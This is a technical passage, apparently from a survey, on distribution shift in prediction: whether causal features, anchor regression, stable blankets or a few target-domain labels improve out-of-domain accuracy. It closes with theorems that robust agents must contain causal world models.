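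On the diabetes task, the best model is only about one percentage point more accurate than a constant guess in the training domain, because most people do not have diabetes. On the income task, the gap is roughly ten points. Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight, and reached the same conclusions.

Five tasks had features that were plausibly anti-causal. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But in all five tasks, adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. Features that don't improve on a constant guess alone can still help when combined with others. For example, high blood pressure raises a person's chance of having diabetes, but not above 50%, so the best guess from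 blood pressure alone is still "no diabetes". If obesity and poor general health have already raised the chance to just under 50%, high blood pressure can push it over 50% and change the guess.

Training methods designed to find causal or invariant structure did no better. Nastl and Hardt ran five, including invariant risk minimisation (IRM), on the eight tasks with several training domains, and none beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. Gardner and colleagues had compared 19 methods on 15 tasks and found that none consistently outperformed well-tuned decision-tree ensembles such as XGBoost. Methods meant to make models robust did shrink the shift gap, but by lowering accuracy in the training domain rather than raising it in the new one. Across tasks and methods, accuracy in the two domains rose together, with a correlation of 0.81. Results on DomainBed, a suite of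 image tests, had also shown no consistent improvement over ordinary training.

In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) trace such results to theory that assumes either many diverse training domains or knowledge of the target domain. With only a few training domains, a method that forces its representation to look the same in all of them may discard information needed in a new one.

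Algorithms that try to discover causes from data mostly returned nothing. Invariant causal prediction, which looks for features whose relation to the target is the same in every training domain, returned causes in one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which infers a causal graph from patterns of statistical independence, returned some in four of 14. For diabetes it selected high blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt regard as an effect. In a preliminary run on 1,000 records, another algorithm returned being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment. Kostin and colleagues note that invariant causal prediction often returns an empty set when the training domains are too similar or a hidden variable confounds the target. These failures therefore provide little evidence about whether real causes would have helped.

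### Checking the sorting

Because some features were probably in the wrong group, Nastl and Hardt trained about 460,000 more models, most of them for robustness checks. They removed each causal feature in turn, and added each left-out feature in turn to the arguably causal set. They also drew 500 random sets of features for each of 14 tasks to test whether any selection would beat the full set. Those 500 draws cover nearly every possible selection for the childhood lead task, which has seven features, but only a tiny fraction of the roughly 18 quadrillion for the voting task, which has 54.

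Only ASSISTments produced exceptions. The task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly at the first attempt, and every selection that beat the full set left out the skill that the question tests (rounding, for instance). That skill is about as clear a cause of the answer as any feature in the study. Nastl and Hardt don't explain the result, but they observe that the mix of skills differs greatly between the training and test schools. A model may have learned little about skills that were rare in training. If so, including a true cause made predictions worse because the new domain goes beyond the training data. The exception is evidence against using every feature by default, but it doesn't support selecting features by whether they are causes.

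### When the best classifier stays the best

Nastl and Hardt offer a simple reason why using everything could work. Suppose the new domain contains the same kinds of people as the old one, in different proportions. Write $P$ for the old distribution and $Q$ for the new one, and let $w(x)>0$ be the factor by which people with features $x$ have become more or less common, so that $Q(x,y)=w(x)\,P(x,y)$. Then

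$$Q(y \mid x)=\frac{w(x)\,P(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}w(x)\,P(x,y')}=P(y \mid x)$$

The best classifier picks the most probable label for each $x$, so the weight cancels and the same classifier is best in both domains. No classifier restricted to fewer columns can beat it, because a classifier with access to all of them can ignore some.

Dropping columns can even make a model less stable. Split the features into those we keep, $x_C$, and those we drop, $x_R$. In the new domain,

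$$Q(y \mid x_C)=\sum_{x_R}P(y \mid x_C,x_R)\,Q(x_R \mid x_C)$$

and the last factor can change. Suppose that 30% of obese people and 10% of others have diabetes everywhere, and that 20% of people are obese in the old domain and 60% in the new one. A model that sees obesity gives the right probabilities in both. A model that does not will predict 14% for everyone, when the true rate in the new domain is 22%. This might explain why the smallest feature sets often had the largest shift gaps.

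The weights must depend only on the features, a condition that Nastl and Hardt do not state explicitly. Weights that also depend on the label do not cancel. In the specialist ward example, sick patients are 20 times as common as in general practice and healthy ones about 0.8 times as common. Both weights are positive, yet the best guess for a patient with the symptom changes from "healthy" to "ill". The argument also fails for inputs that never occurred in training. Finally, it applies to the best possible classifier, and a model may not come close to that where training examples were rare.

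Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, prove a related result for domains made up of sub-groups. They study a game in which an adversary creates new test distributions by changing how common each training sub-group is. ERM, or a version of it with added noise, is minimax-optimal in this game, meaning that no method has a better worst-case guarantee.

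It is unclear how closely real tables fit this picture. Gardner and colleagues found that the shift gap was larger where label frequencies had changed more (a correlation of about 0.7) and had no clear link with changes in $P(Y \mid X)$. But label frequencies can also change under a harmless reweighting, as in the obesity example. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which covers 7,650 shifts between places in three US datasets, argues instead that changes in $P(Y \mid X)$ are common in tables because important variables are missing.

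### Causes that work only in some places

The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright has argued that causal regularities often have a narrower scope than people think. Nastl and Hardt cite her work and a standard example from education, in which smaller classes seem to have improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. They add that such variation is normal and that social scientists generally see no reason to expect causal relationships to be universal.

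The whole causal argument assumes that the equation for $Y$ is the same in every domain, and this objection is to that assumption. If class size has a large effect in one state and a small one in another, it is a cause in both, but a model that relies on it will still be wrong when trained in one state and used in the other.

A defender of causal models can answer that the equation was incomplete. Perhaps small classes help only where there are enough trained teachers, and an equation that included the supply of teachers would hold in both states. That may well be true, but a predictor can use that equation only if the table records the supply of teachers. The same problem arises with food stamps, because US states have different eligibility rules and the household survey in TableShift does not record them. Two identical households in different states can therefore differ in whether they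 qualify. Someone who has to work with the table as it is can't rely on a relation that is stable only when an unrecorded variable is taken into account.

### Hidden causes and their proxies

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute Nastl and Hardt's findings mainly to unrecorded variables. They argue that domains usually differ because an unrecorded variable that affects both the inputs and the target has changed. The recorded causes then have no stable relation to the target, and non-causal features may help because they carry information about that variable.

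We can illustrate this by adding a proxy, $W := H + N_W$, to the confounded example from the previous section, where $X := H + N_X$, $Y := X + H + N_Y$ and $H$ is hidden. The proxy neither causes $Y$ nor results from it. As before, $H$ and the noise terms have variance 1. The best predictor from $X$ alone is $1.5X$, and the best from $X$ and $W$ is $X+(X+W)/3$. If the average of $H$ rises from 0 to 2 in a new domain, the mean squared errors of the unchanged predictors are as follows.

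| Domain | True causal effect of $X$ only | Best fit on $X$ | Best fit on $X$ and the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Average of $H$ rises by 2 | 6.00 | 2.50 | 1.78 |

The predictor with the non-causal feature is the most accurate in both domains and loses the least accuracy between them. The predictor that uses the exact causal effect of $X$ does worst, because it has no input that reflects the change in $H$.

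When Nastl and Hardt removed non-causal features one at a time, several of those that mattered looked like proxies of this sort. Marital status and employer-provided insurance helped predict income, probably because both reflect a person's economic circumstances. The hospital's identity helped predict sepsis, and hospitals serve populations with different risks.

Reddy and colleagues' own evidence is uneven. In a simulation, $Y$ rose with $X$ inside every domain, but a model fitted to the pooled data showed $Y$ falling as $X$ rose. IRM and two other robust training methods produced a similar error. A linear model given summary statistics of $X$ for each domain recovered the right direction, and adding a proxy for the hidden variable reduced the error further. Reddy and colleagues also estimated, on eight TableShift tasks, how much the domain reveals about the label once the inputs are known,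 and took the results as a sign of hidden confounding. For seven of the tasks the estimate is around 2, which is impossible because a yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit of information.

They also present a theorem that models should learn domain-specific relations whenever a hidden variable $H$ affects both the inputs $X$ and the target $Y$. The theorem implies that $X$ carries exactly as much information about $Y$ in the pooled data as it does within domains, which is false in general. If $H$ is constant within each domain and $X$ has almost no effect on $Y$, then $X$ can predict $Y$ well in the pooled data but hardly at all within any one domain. The case for proxies does not need this theorem, as the table above shows.

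### How hard a test was it?

Some replies concern the study's design, because its causal sets leave out widely accepted causes, such as obesity for diabetes. The causal set for hospital mortality has five of 7,491 features: age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. Unsurprisingly, a model can't predict from these which intensive-care patients will die. The theory predicts stability when a model uses all the direct causes, so the poor results of the smallest sets mainly show that a short list of safe causes is a bad basis for prediction.

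The arguably causal sets are a fairer stand-in for the causes, and here the advantage of using everything is much smaller. Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on their eight tasks with the same grouping of features. Their average accuracies in the new domain, in per cent, were:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Neural network | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
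| Group DRO | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| IRM | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
| V-REx | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

Group DRO trains for the worst-off group, and V-REx penalises differences in error between training domains. Going from causal to arguably causal features raised accuracy by 1.8 to 6.9 points. Adding the remaining features changed it by between −1.2 and +1.9 points, and three of the five methods did slightly better without them. These averages come from five random settings per method rather than tuned ones, so they do not overturn the original result, and the strongest method still did best with all features. They suggest that most of the benefit comes from features that plausibly are causes, though many of the arguably causal features may also be effects of the target.

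Another reply is that the shifts were too mild or of the wrong kind. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, causal features did better only when a strong shift affected the anti-causal features alone. Kostin and colleagues reached a compatible result for linear causal models in 2026. They found that candidate sets of features differ widely in error when shifts are large, which is when causal knowledge is most useful. The real datasets contain few strong shifts confined to anti-causal features. Only five of the 16 tasks have any features classified as anti-causal, and in four of those (income, unemployment, diabetes and hypertension) the best ordinary models in TableShift lost less than 5 points in the new domain. The TableShift tasks with the largest losses, such as ASSISTments, have none. Nastl and Hardt's study therefore hardly tests the situation in which anti-causal features are, in theory,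 most dangerous, though it does suggest that this situation is uncommon in the tables researchers usually work with.

Finally, the minimax theorem is about the worst domain in a family, whereas each task here has one test domain. Nastl and Hardt accept this and write that their findings "don't contradict the theory", but they doubt whether its assumptions are realistic for tabular data. They think the burden of proof is now on those who favour causal methods to produce real datasets on which the methods succeed.

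### Two medical cases

Nastl and Hardt name two medical prediction problems where causal methods might prove useful. In the 1990s, Gregory Cooper and colleagues used records from 78 US hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues later pointed out that hospitals routinely sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. A model trained on such records learns to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. Its predictions are accurate as long as the hospitals keep their policy, but if doctors use the model to send asthmatic patients home, those patients lose the treatment that lowered their risk. Using the model then causes a distribution shift by changing the relationship between asthma and death that the model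 relied on. None of the 16 tasks involves this kind of shift, because their predictions had no effect on what happened to people.

In the other case, Bret Nestor and colleagues trained models on a hospital's intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital's information system changed, and models trained on the raw measurements became much less accurate. Models that used measurements grouped into expert-defined clinical concepts largely kept their accuracy. Nastl and Hardt say that this supports causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relationships. But a plainer explanation is that each concept groups different recordings of the same bodily quantity, so it keeps its meaning when the software changes, whether or not that quantity causes the outcome.

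## The case for using unstable features in proportion to the expected shift

A model can drop an unstable feature, use it at full strength, or give it some weight in between. If a hospital expects the link between lung damage and coughing to weaken, it can keep coughing in its model but give it less weight. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, who developed much of the theory behind causal predictors, also helped to develop this middle position, because real shifts are seldom as large as the minimax argument allows.

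### Setting the weight

Take the two-input example again, with $Y := X_1 + N$ and $X_2 := Y + M$, where $N$ has variance 1 and $M$ has variance $v$ (1 in training). Suppose we put weight $w$ on the effect $X_2$ and $1-w$ on the cause $X_1$. The prediction error is then $(1-w)N - wM$, with a mean square of

$$(1-w)^2 + w^2 v$$

The error is smallest at $w = 1/(1+v)$, where it equals $v/(1+v)$. At $v=3$ the best weight is 0.25 and the error is 0.75, whereas the equal-weights and cause-only predictors both have an error of 1. As $v$ grows, the best weight falls towards zero and the predictor approaches the cause-only one.

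We can choose a useful weight without knowing $v$ exactly. For any fixed weight, the error rises with $v$, so a predictor tuned to the largest plausible value $V$ has an error of at most $V/(1+V)$ when $v$ is below $V$. No other linear predictor has a lower worst-case error over this range. The error is also linear in $v$, so the same weight is best on average if $v$ varies between domains with a mean of $V$.

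| Noise in the effect, $v$ | Equal weights ($w=0.5$) | Tuned to $v=3$ ($w=0.25$) | Cause only ($w=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 2.50 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The tuned predictor is slightly less accurate than equal weights if nothing changes, but it has a lower error than the causal predictor until $v$ reaches $2V+1$, which is 7 here. It therefore still beats the causal predictor if $v$ turns out to be twice the forecast. It does less well under a different kind of shift. If the link changes sign, so that $X_2 := -Y + M$, its error is 1.88, compared with 3.5 for equal weights and 1 for the cause alone.

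Ordinary training already partly discounts unstable features when the training data contain some of the shift. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) studies the same example but adds to the equation for $X_2$ a term $I$ that is constant within each domain and differs between domains. Least squares on the pooled data gives $X_2$ a weight of $1/(2+\mathrm{Var}(I))$, which is the formula above with $v = 1+\mathrm{Var}(I)$. Pooling therefore sets about the right weight for new domains that vary as much as the training domains did, which may be why Nastl and Hardt found that using every feature worked so well. If a new domain shifts further than the training domains did, pooling gives $X_2$ too much weight.

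### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, turned this into a method that lets the user choose how much further out to look. It needs an "anchor" $A$, a variable that affects the system without being affected by it, such as the hospital, the date or the experimental batch. Only the training data have to record it. For a linear predictor with coefficients $b$ and error $r = Y - X^\top b$, let $P_A r$ be the part of the error that a linear regression on $A$ can predict. If $A$ is the hospital, $P_A r$ is simply each hospital's average error. Anchor regression picks the $b$ that minimises

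$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - P_A r)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r)^2\big]$$

The second term penalises a model that predicts too high in some hospitals and too low in others, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty. At $\gamma=0$ the method ignores differences between hospital averages. At $\gamma=1$ the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is least squares. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the method approaches instrumental-variables regression, a standard way of estimating causal effects in economics. This limit gives the causal coefficients if the anchor influences $Y$ only through $X$ and moves $X$ enough to identify the effects.

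In the two-input example, suppose there are two equally large hospitals, one that adds 1 to every cough score and one that subtracts 1. The objective becomes $(1-w)^2 + w^2 + \gamma w^2$, which is minimised at $w = 1/(2+\gamma)$. The cough's weight is 1/2 at $\gamma=0$, 1/3 at $\gamma=1$ and 1/4 at $\gamma=2$, and it approaches 0 as $\gamma$ grows.

The main theorem is that, in a linear structural causal model, the objective for a given $\gamma$ equals the largest mean squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts point in the directions in which the anchor already moves the variables, and their squared size is at most $\gamma$ times that in the training data. Setting $\gamma=4$ therefore protects against shifts up to twice as large as those between the training domains, while least squares protects only against shifts as large as those already seen.

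Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with a cause that shares a hidden cause $H$ with the target: $X := A + H + N_X$ and $Y := X + 2H + N_Y$, where $A$ is 1 or −1 and the other terms have variance 1. The true effect of $X$ is 1, but $X$ also carries information about $H$, so a larger coefficient predicts better as long as $X$ does not shift much. Solving for the best coefficient gives $(\gamma+4)/(\gamma+2)$. If a new domain replaces $A$ with a fixed shift $t$, the errors are:

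| Shift $t$ | $\gamma=0$ (coefficient 2) | Least squares (1.67) | $\gamma=5$ (1.29) | Causal (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1.8 | 6.24 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 28.00 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient performs best of the four only under the largest shift. In a second example, where the shift acts on $H$ instead of $X$, it performs worse than the other three at every size of shift.

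Their test on real data used 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The model had to predict rentals from temperature, apparent temperature, humidity and wind speed, with the day as the anchor. On bad days (the 90th percentile of daily error), anchor regression with $\gamma$ near 2 reduced the error by 10% compared with least squares. On the easiest days, a $\gamma$ of about 0.35 worked best. The improvement is modest, and they chose $\gamma$ using the days on which they measured it. In practice, they recommend choosing $\gamma$ by cross-validation on days left out of training, which assumes that future days will vary in much the same way as past ones.

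### Which features are safe

Researchers sometimes know which mechanisms a shift will affect but not how large it will be. A selection diagram records this knowledge in a causal graph, with an extra node for the change of domain and an arrow from that node to every variable whose equation or noise may differ between domains. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's transportability theory uses these diagrams to work out which quantities in a new domain can be calculated from data collected elsewhere.

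A set of features is safe for prediction if it blocks every path in the diagram between the shift node and $Y$. Using a feature blocks a path if the feature is in the middle of a chain of arrows or is a common cause of its neighbours on the path. If two arrows on the path point into the same variable, the path is blocked unless the model uses that variable or one of its effects.

The last part of the rule means that checking features one at a time can't establish whether a set of them is safe. Suppose that colds also cause coughing, and that colds are more common in the new town. The shift node points only to colds, so damaged lungs produce coughs as before. A model that uses smoking alone is safe. Adding the cough makes it unsafe, because a coughing patient in the new town is more likely to have just a cold. Adding a record of colds as well makes the model safe again.

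When there are no hidden confounders, the most useful safe set is the stable blanket described earlier. It contains every feature that adds information about $Y$ if nothing shifts, and only the direct causes of $Y$ if every other variable shifts. Pfister and colleagues, who introduced it, prove that no other set whose average relation to $Y$ is the same in all domains predicts $Y$ with lower mean squared error. A predictor that keeps an unstable feature at a reduced weight can still do better if the shift is limited.

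Finding the stable blanket requires knowing the causal graph. Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, try to avoid this requirement by using unlabelled records from the new domain. In their example, researchers have three blood measurements from untreated mice but only the first and third from mice given a drug, and want to predict the second in the treated mice. The third measurement is the better predictor in untreated mice, but the drug changes its relation to the second. They search for statistical independences that show which features separate the target from the change of domain. They have to assume that the drug does not act directly on the target, and that independences involving the target in the old domain also hold in the new one.

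### A few labels from the new domain

In the skin-cancer model of Kostin and colleagues, part of the causal diagram is unknown. The two patient populations differ in skin tone, which shifts one group of symptoms. The other symptoms may or may not shift, so it is unclear whether they are safe to use alongside the causes.

They put numbers on this with a linear version: $Y := X_1 + X_2 + U_Y$, $X_3 := Y + U_3$ and $X_4 := Y + U_4$, where each noise term has variance 1. In the new population $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each move by $t$, while the equation for $X_4$ does not change. A model trained on the old population then has these errors in the new one:

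| Features used | Error in the new population |
|---|---|
| Causes ($X_1$, $X_2$) | 1 |
| Causes and the stable symptom ($X_1$, $X_2$, $X_4$) | 1/2 |
| All four | $1/3 + t^2/9$ |

The full model has the lowest error of the three until $t$ reaches about 1.22, where it ties with the stable set at 0.5. Someone who knew only that $t$ was at most 1.22 could do better than both by reducing the weight on $X_3$, which would lower the worst-case error to 0.42.

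Kostin and colleagues consider the case where $t$ is unknown but a few patients in the new population have a confirmed diagnosis. They ask when a list of feature sets that might be invariant lets a learner do better than it could without the list, given plenty of data from an old domain and $n$ labelled examples from the new one.

The answer depends on the target-risk margin $\Delta$, the difference in new-domain error between a candidate and the best candidate on the list. With $n$ labelled examples, a margin of about $\log K / n$ is enough to exploit a list of $K$ candidates, provided that the old data are plentiful and the best candidate is close to the best possible linear predictor. For a list of two, this means about $1/\Delta$ labelled examples, as mentioned earlier. A matching lower bound shows that with fewer examples, any algorithm will have an excess error of at least $\Delta/8$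 on some problem of this kind, with a probability that does not shrink to zero. Whether longer lists require the factor $\log K$ is an open question.

The obvious approach, which is to pick whichever candidate has the lowest error on the $n$ examples, can need a much larger margin, about $\sqrt{\log K / n}$. For eight candidates and a margin of 0.05, and ignoring constants, that means about 830 labelled examples instead of about 40. Their procedure gets the faster rate in two steps, after fitting one model per candidate set on the old data and splitting the new examples into two halves:

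1. Fit a model to the first half alone. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ from this model's by more than its own likely error, which is of order $d/n$ for $d$ features. If no candidate is left, use the model fitted to the new data. This prevents the old data from doing harm.
2. On the second half, form a weighted average of the remaining candidates. Discard those whose predictions are further from the average than about $\log K / n$, where $K$ now counts only the survivors, and repeat until no more drop out.

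In the skin-cancer model, the margin between the full model and the stable set is the difference between $t^2/9$ and $1/6$. At $t=3$ the margin is 0.83, and a handful of labels is enough to choose between them. At $t=1.5$ it is 0.08, so the choice needs about ten times as many labels, though a wrong choice also does less harm. Simulations with four and eight labelled examples agree with this. The procedure followed the full model for small shifts and the stable set for large ones. For medium shifts, four examples were too few, and the procedure's error rose above that of the stable set, by more when the lists were longer.

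The theorem applies to any list of feature sets, causal or not. Causal knowledge helps by shortening the list, but the required margin grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so cutting 512 candidates to 8 reduces the margin only by a factor of three. Even complete knowledge may not shorten the list much if the list has to contain the best set for every possible new domain. Kostin and colleagues construct a model in which only one of $d$ features can shift and that feature is known, yet the list still needs more than half of all $2^d$ sets.

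They tried the procedure on three real datasets. The first comes from the light tunnel that Kühne and colleagues also used. The dataset had nine variables, three training domains with 10,000 samples each, and a new domain in which a change to the apparatus caused a strong shift. Averaged over 50 runs, the model trained on the old data had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and invariant causal prediction. The two-step procedure had a low error with few labels from the new domain. But the other three methods used no such labels, so part of the difference comes from extra supervision. Picking the best candidate is a fairer comparison because it used the same labels. The two-step procedure beat it only when more labels were available.

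The second dataset records the activity of ten genes in human cells. The task was to predict one gene's activity from that of the other nine, using between 5 and 60 labelled cells from the gene-knockdown experiment with the largest shift. No feature set passed the tests for invariance, so the researchers put all 512 possible sets on the list. Any gain would be due to the selection procedure, since it had no causal knowledge to use.

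The third task was to estimate the brightness of the tunnel's lamp from camera images, using a frozen CLIP model to turn each image into 512 numbers. The 21 candidates were linear predictors trained with ERM, IRM or group DRO on every combination of three domains. The three methods gave nearly identical models when trained on all three domains, and all of them had high errors in the new domain. Of the methods that used the new labels, only the two-step procedure did about as well as the best candidate or a model trained on the new labels alone, whichever was better. In all three experiments, the researchers set the cut-offs with a rule of thumb that does not guarantee that their theorem's conditions hold.

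### Calculating the worst case

Even without labels from the new domain, a selection diagram may put an upper limit on a predictor's error there. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a way to calculate that limit by searching all the causal models that fit the training data and the diagram for the one in which the predictor has the highest error. The method models the unknown mechanisms with neural networks, and uses the same network for two domains wherever the diagram rules out a difference between them.

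In one of their examples, ten yes-or-no causes determine $Y$, except that a hidden factor flips it 20% of the time. A feature $W$ reveals that factor almost perfectly in training but not in the new domain. In every domain, a feature $Z$ copies $Y$ 90% of the time and $W$ the other 10%.

| Predictor | Error, training domain 1 | Error, training domain 2 | Error, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% |
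| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

$Z$ is an effect of $Y$ and depends partly on an unstable feature, but its error is at most 10% because it equals $Y$ at least 90% of the time. In the search, the first predictor's worst-case error was 90%, well above its 49% error in this new domain.

Jalaldoust and colleagues also use the search to train predictors. They find the worst domain for the current predictor, generate data from it, retrain on all the data generated so far, and repeat. In the example, this produced a predictor that uses only $Z$. They then applied the procedure to Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. When the role of colour could change in any way, the worst-case error was about 95% for ERM, 90% for group DRO and 65% for IRM, all worse than guessing.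 Their method's error was about 25%, the same as that of a classifier trained on grey images. They note that the comparison is not direct, because only their method had the diagram, which marks colour as the thing that may change.

### What someone has to know in advance

Each of these methods replaces the assumption of unlimited shifts with more specific information, which has to come from somewhere.

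| Method | What it needs besides labelled training data |
|---|---|
| Weighting by expected shift | The largest or average size of the shift |
| Anchor regression | An anchor variable, a value for $\gamma$, and new shifts in the same directions as past ones |
| Stable blanket | The causal graph and the list of shifted mechanisms, or training domains varied enough to reveal them |
| Magliacane and colleagues | Unlabelled data from the new domain, and no direct effect of the domain on $Y$ |
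| Kostin and colleagues | A list of candidate feature sets and some labelled data from the new domain |
| Partial transportability | The complete selection diagram |

Only the labelled examples in the table measure the relation between the features and $Y$ in the new domain. The other items are background knowledge, unlabelled data or extrapolation from earlier shifts. A hospital that knows a cough suppressant is about to come into use can fill in its row of the table. It is much harder to say what the graph is, or which of its arrows will change, for a photograph or a paragraph of text, where nobody has named the variables.

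## The case that broad training produces causal structure by itself

Nobody can draw a complete causal graph for photographs or text, but this may not be necessary. A model that has to do well on enough different data or tasks cannot rely on correlations that hold in only some of them. Training might therefore push it towards the causal structure behind the data, even if the training objective doesn't include causes. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves part of this argument: any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment.

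### What a robust agent has to know

An agent here is anything that makes a decision to obtain a payoff, including a classifier. The payoff depends on the decision and on variables in the environment, which may cause one another. A shift can be a local intervention, which sets a variable to a fixed value or changes it by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as turning every "yes" into "no". It can also be a mixture, which applies one intervention with probability $q$ and another with probability $1-q$. The agent knows which shift has happened but cannot retrain. Its regret is the average payoff it loses compared with the best decision rule for the shifted environment.

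Suppose the agent has no regret under any mixture of local interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that its decisions then determine the whole causal graph, and all the probabilities in it, for the variables that lead to the payoff. If the regret is at most $\delta$, the decisions determine an approximate causal model. Its error grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, and it may leave out weak causal links. The converse also holds. Anyone who has the causal model can work out the best decision under each shift, and small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret. (The results cover "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how much the payoff varies but not its average.)

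The theorem supports learning the full causal model and using unstable features as far as each shift allows, which is very different from predicting from causes alone. In the earlier two-input example, the cause-only predictor has twice the lowest possible error in the training domain, so its regret there is high and the theorem does not apply to it. An agent with low regret has to adjust the weight it puts on the effect for each shift, which requires knowing how the target produces the effect.

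### The point where the best decision switches

In the proof, we recover the causal model by finding mixtures of interventions at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose exposure to a chemical may cause a disease. A doctor scores 1 for treating a patient who is ill, −1 for treating one who is healthy, and 0 for not treating. We know these scores, but otherwise we can only observe the doctor's decisions.

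First we expose everyone. If $p$ is the probability that an exposed person is ill, treating is worth $2p-1$ on average. Seeing the doctor treat tells us only that $p$ is at least one half. To find its exact value, we mix this intervention with one that makes everyone healthy, in which treating is worth $-1$. If the exposure has a share $q$ of the mixture, treating is worth

$$q(2p-1)-(1-q)=2pq-1$$

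A perfect doctor stops treating when $q$ falls below $1/(2p)$. If we see the switch at $q=0.625$, then $p$ must be 0.8.

Next we prevent all exposure. If the doctor now prefers not to treat, we mix in an intervention that makes everyone ill, and the switch comes at $q=1/(2(1-p))$. A switch at 0.556 means $p=0.1$. Since our intervention on exposure changed the probability of disease from 0.1 to 0.8, exposure must be a cause of the disease. If the disease had led to the exposure instead, we would have found the same $p$ both times. We could not distinguish these two cases using ordinary records of who was exposed and who was ill.

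An imperfect doctor may switch a little early or late. If the doctor's regret is at most 0.05, the first switch could come between 0.594 and 0.656, which would put our estimate of $p$ between 0.76 and 0.84. For larger graphs, the proof works backwards from the payoff, one variable at a time.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes an agent that is already robust and does not show that broad training produces one. Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that it can't learn one its data don't determine. Data from a single domain usually don't determine whether $X$ causes $Y$ or the reverse. By the theorem, then, no learning method can guarantee low regret under every shift in $X$ and $Y$ from such data alone without further assumptions.

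The theorems also require a lot of the agent, which must do well under interventions on all the relevant variables, including ones it cannot observe. The proof works out the probability of each variable for every setting of the others. With 20 yes-or-no variables, that means about 10 million probabilities ($20 \times 2^{19}$). Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much.

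The result shows that someone who knows the variables and the payoffs could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behaviour, but it does not describe what is inside the agent. A huge table listing the best decision for every shift would also meet the condition, though no part of it would look like a causal graph.

The original proof covers only decisions that leave the environment unchanged, such as labelling an image. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the proof to agents whose actions affect their surroundings, such as a robot in a factory.

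### Agents with several steps to plan

A related theorem replaces new environments with new goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study an agent in one environment that it can observe fully. Its goals are sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, and for each goal its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. They prove that its choices determine the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

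$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is about 0.11 when $n=51$ and 0.03 when $n=501$. The proof again relies on a switch in the agent's choice. The agent chooses between two incompatible goals, such as having an action succeed at most $k$ times in a series of attempts or more than $k$ times. The value of $k$ at which its choice changes shows how likely the action is to succeed. An agent that only has goals one step ahead does not need such a model, because its choices can be optimal without revealing anything about these probabilities.

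Richens and colleagues tested this in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound useless, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

This theorem establishes less about OOD generalisation than the 2024 one. Knowing what each action leads to is enough to plan for any goal, but usually not enough to determine whether one part of the current state causes another. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new domains requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

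Several papers in 2026 relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average over a set of tasks. Under that weaker condition, an agent's choices still reveal approximately what its actions do, but not counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in the same case if the agent had acted differently.

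Other results limit what we can conclude about real agents. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider suboptimal agents that choose actions from the current state alone. For any such agent and any $\delta$ below 1, they construct a goal on which the agent breaks the bound. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, and only where the agent performs well. But their procedure takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge only where that probability is already known.

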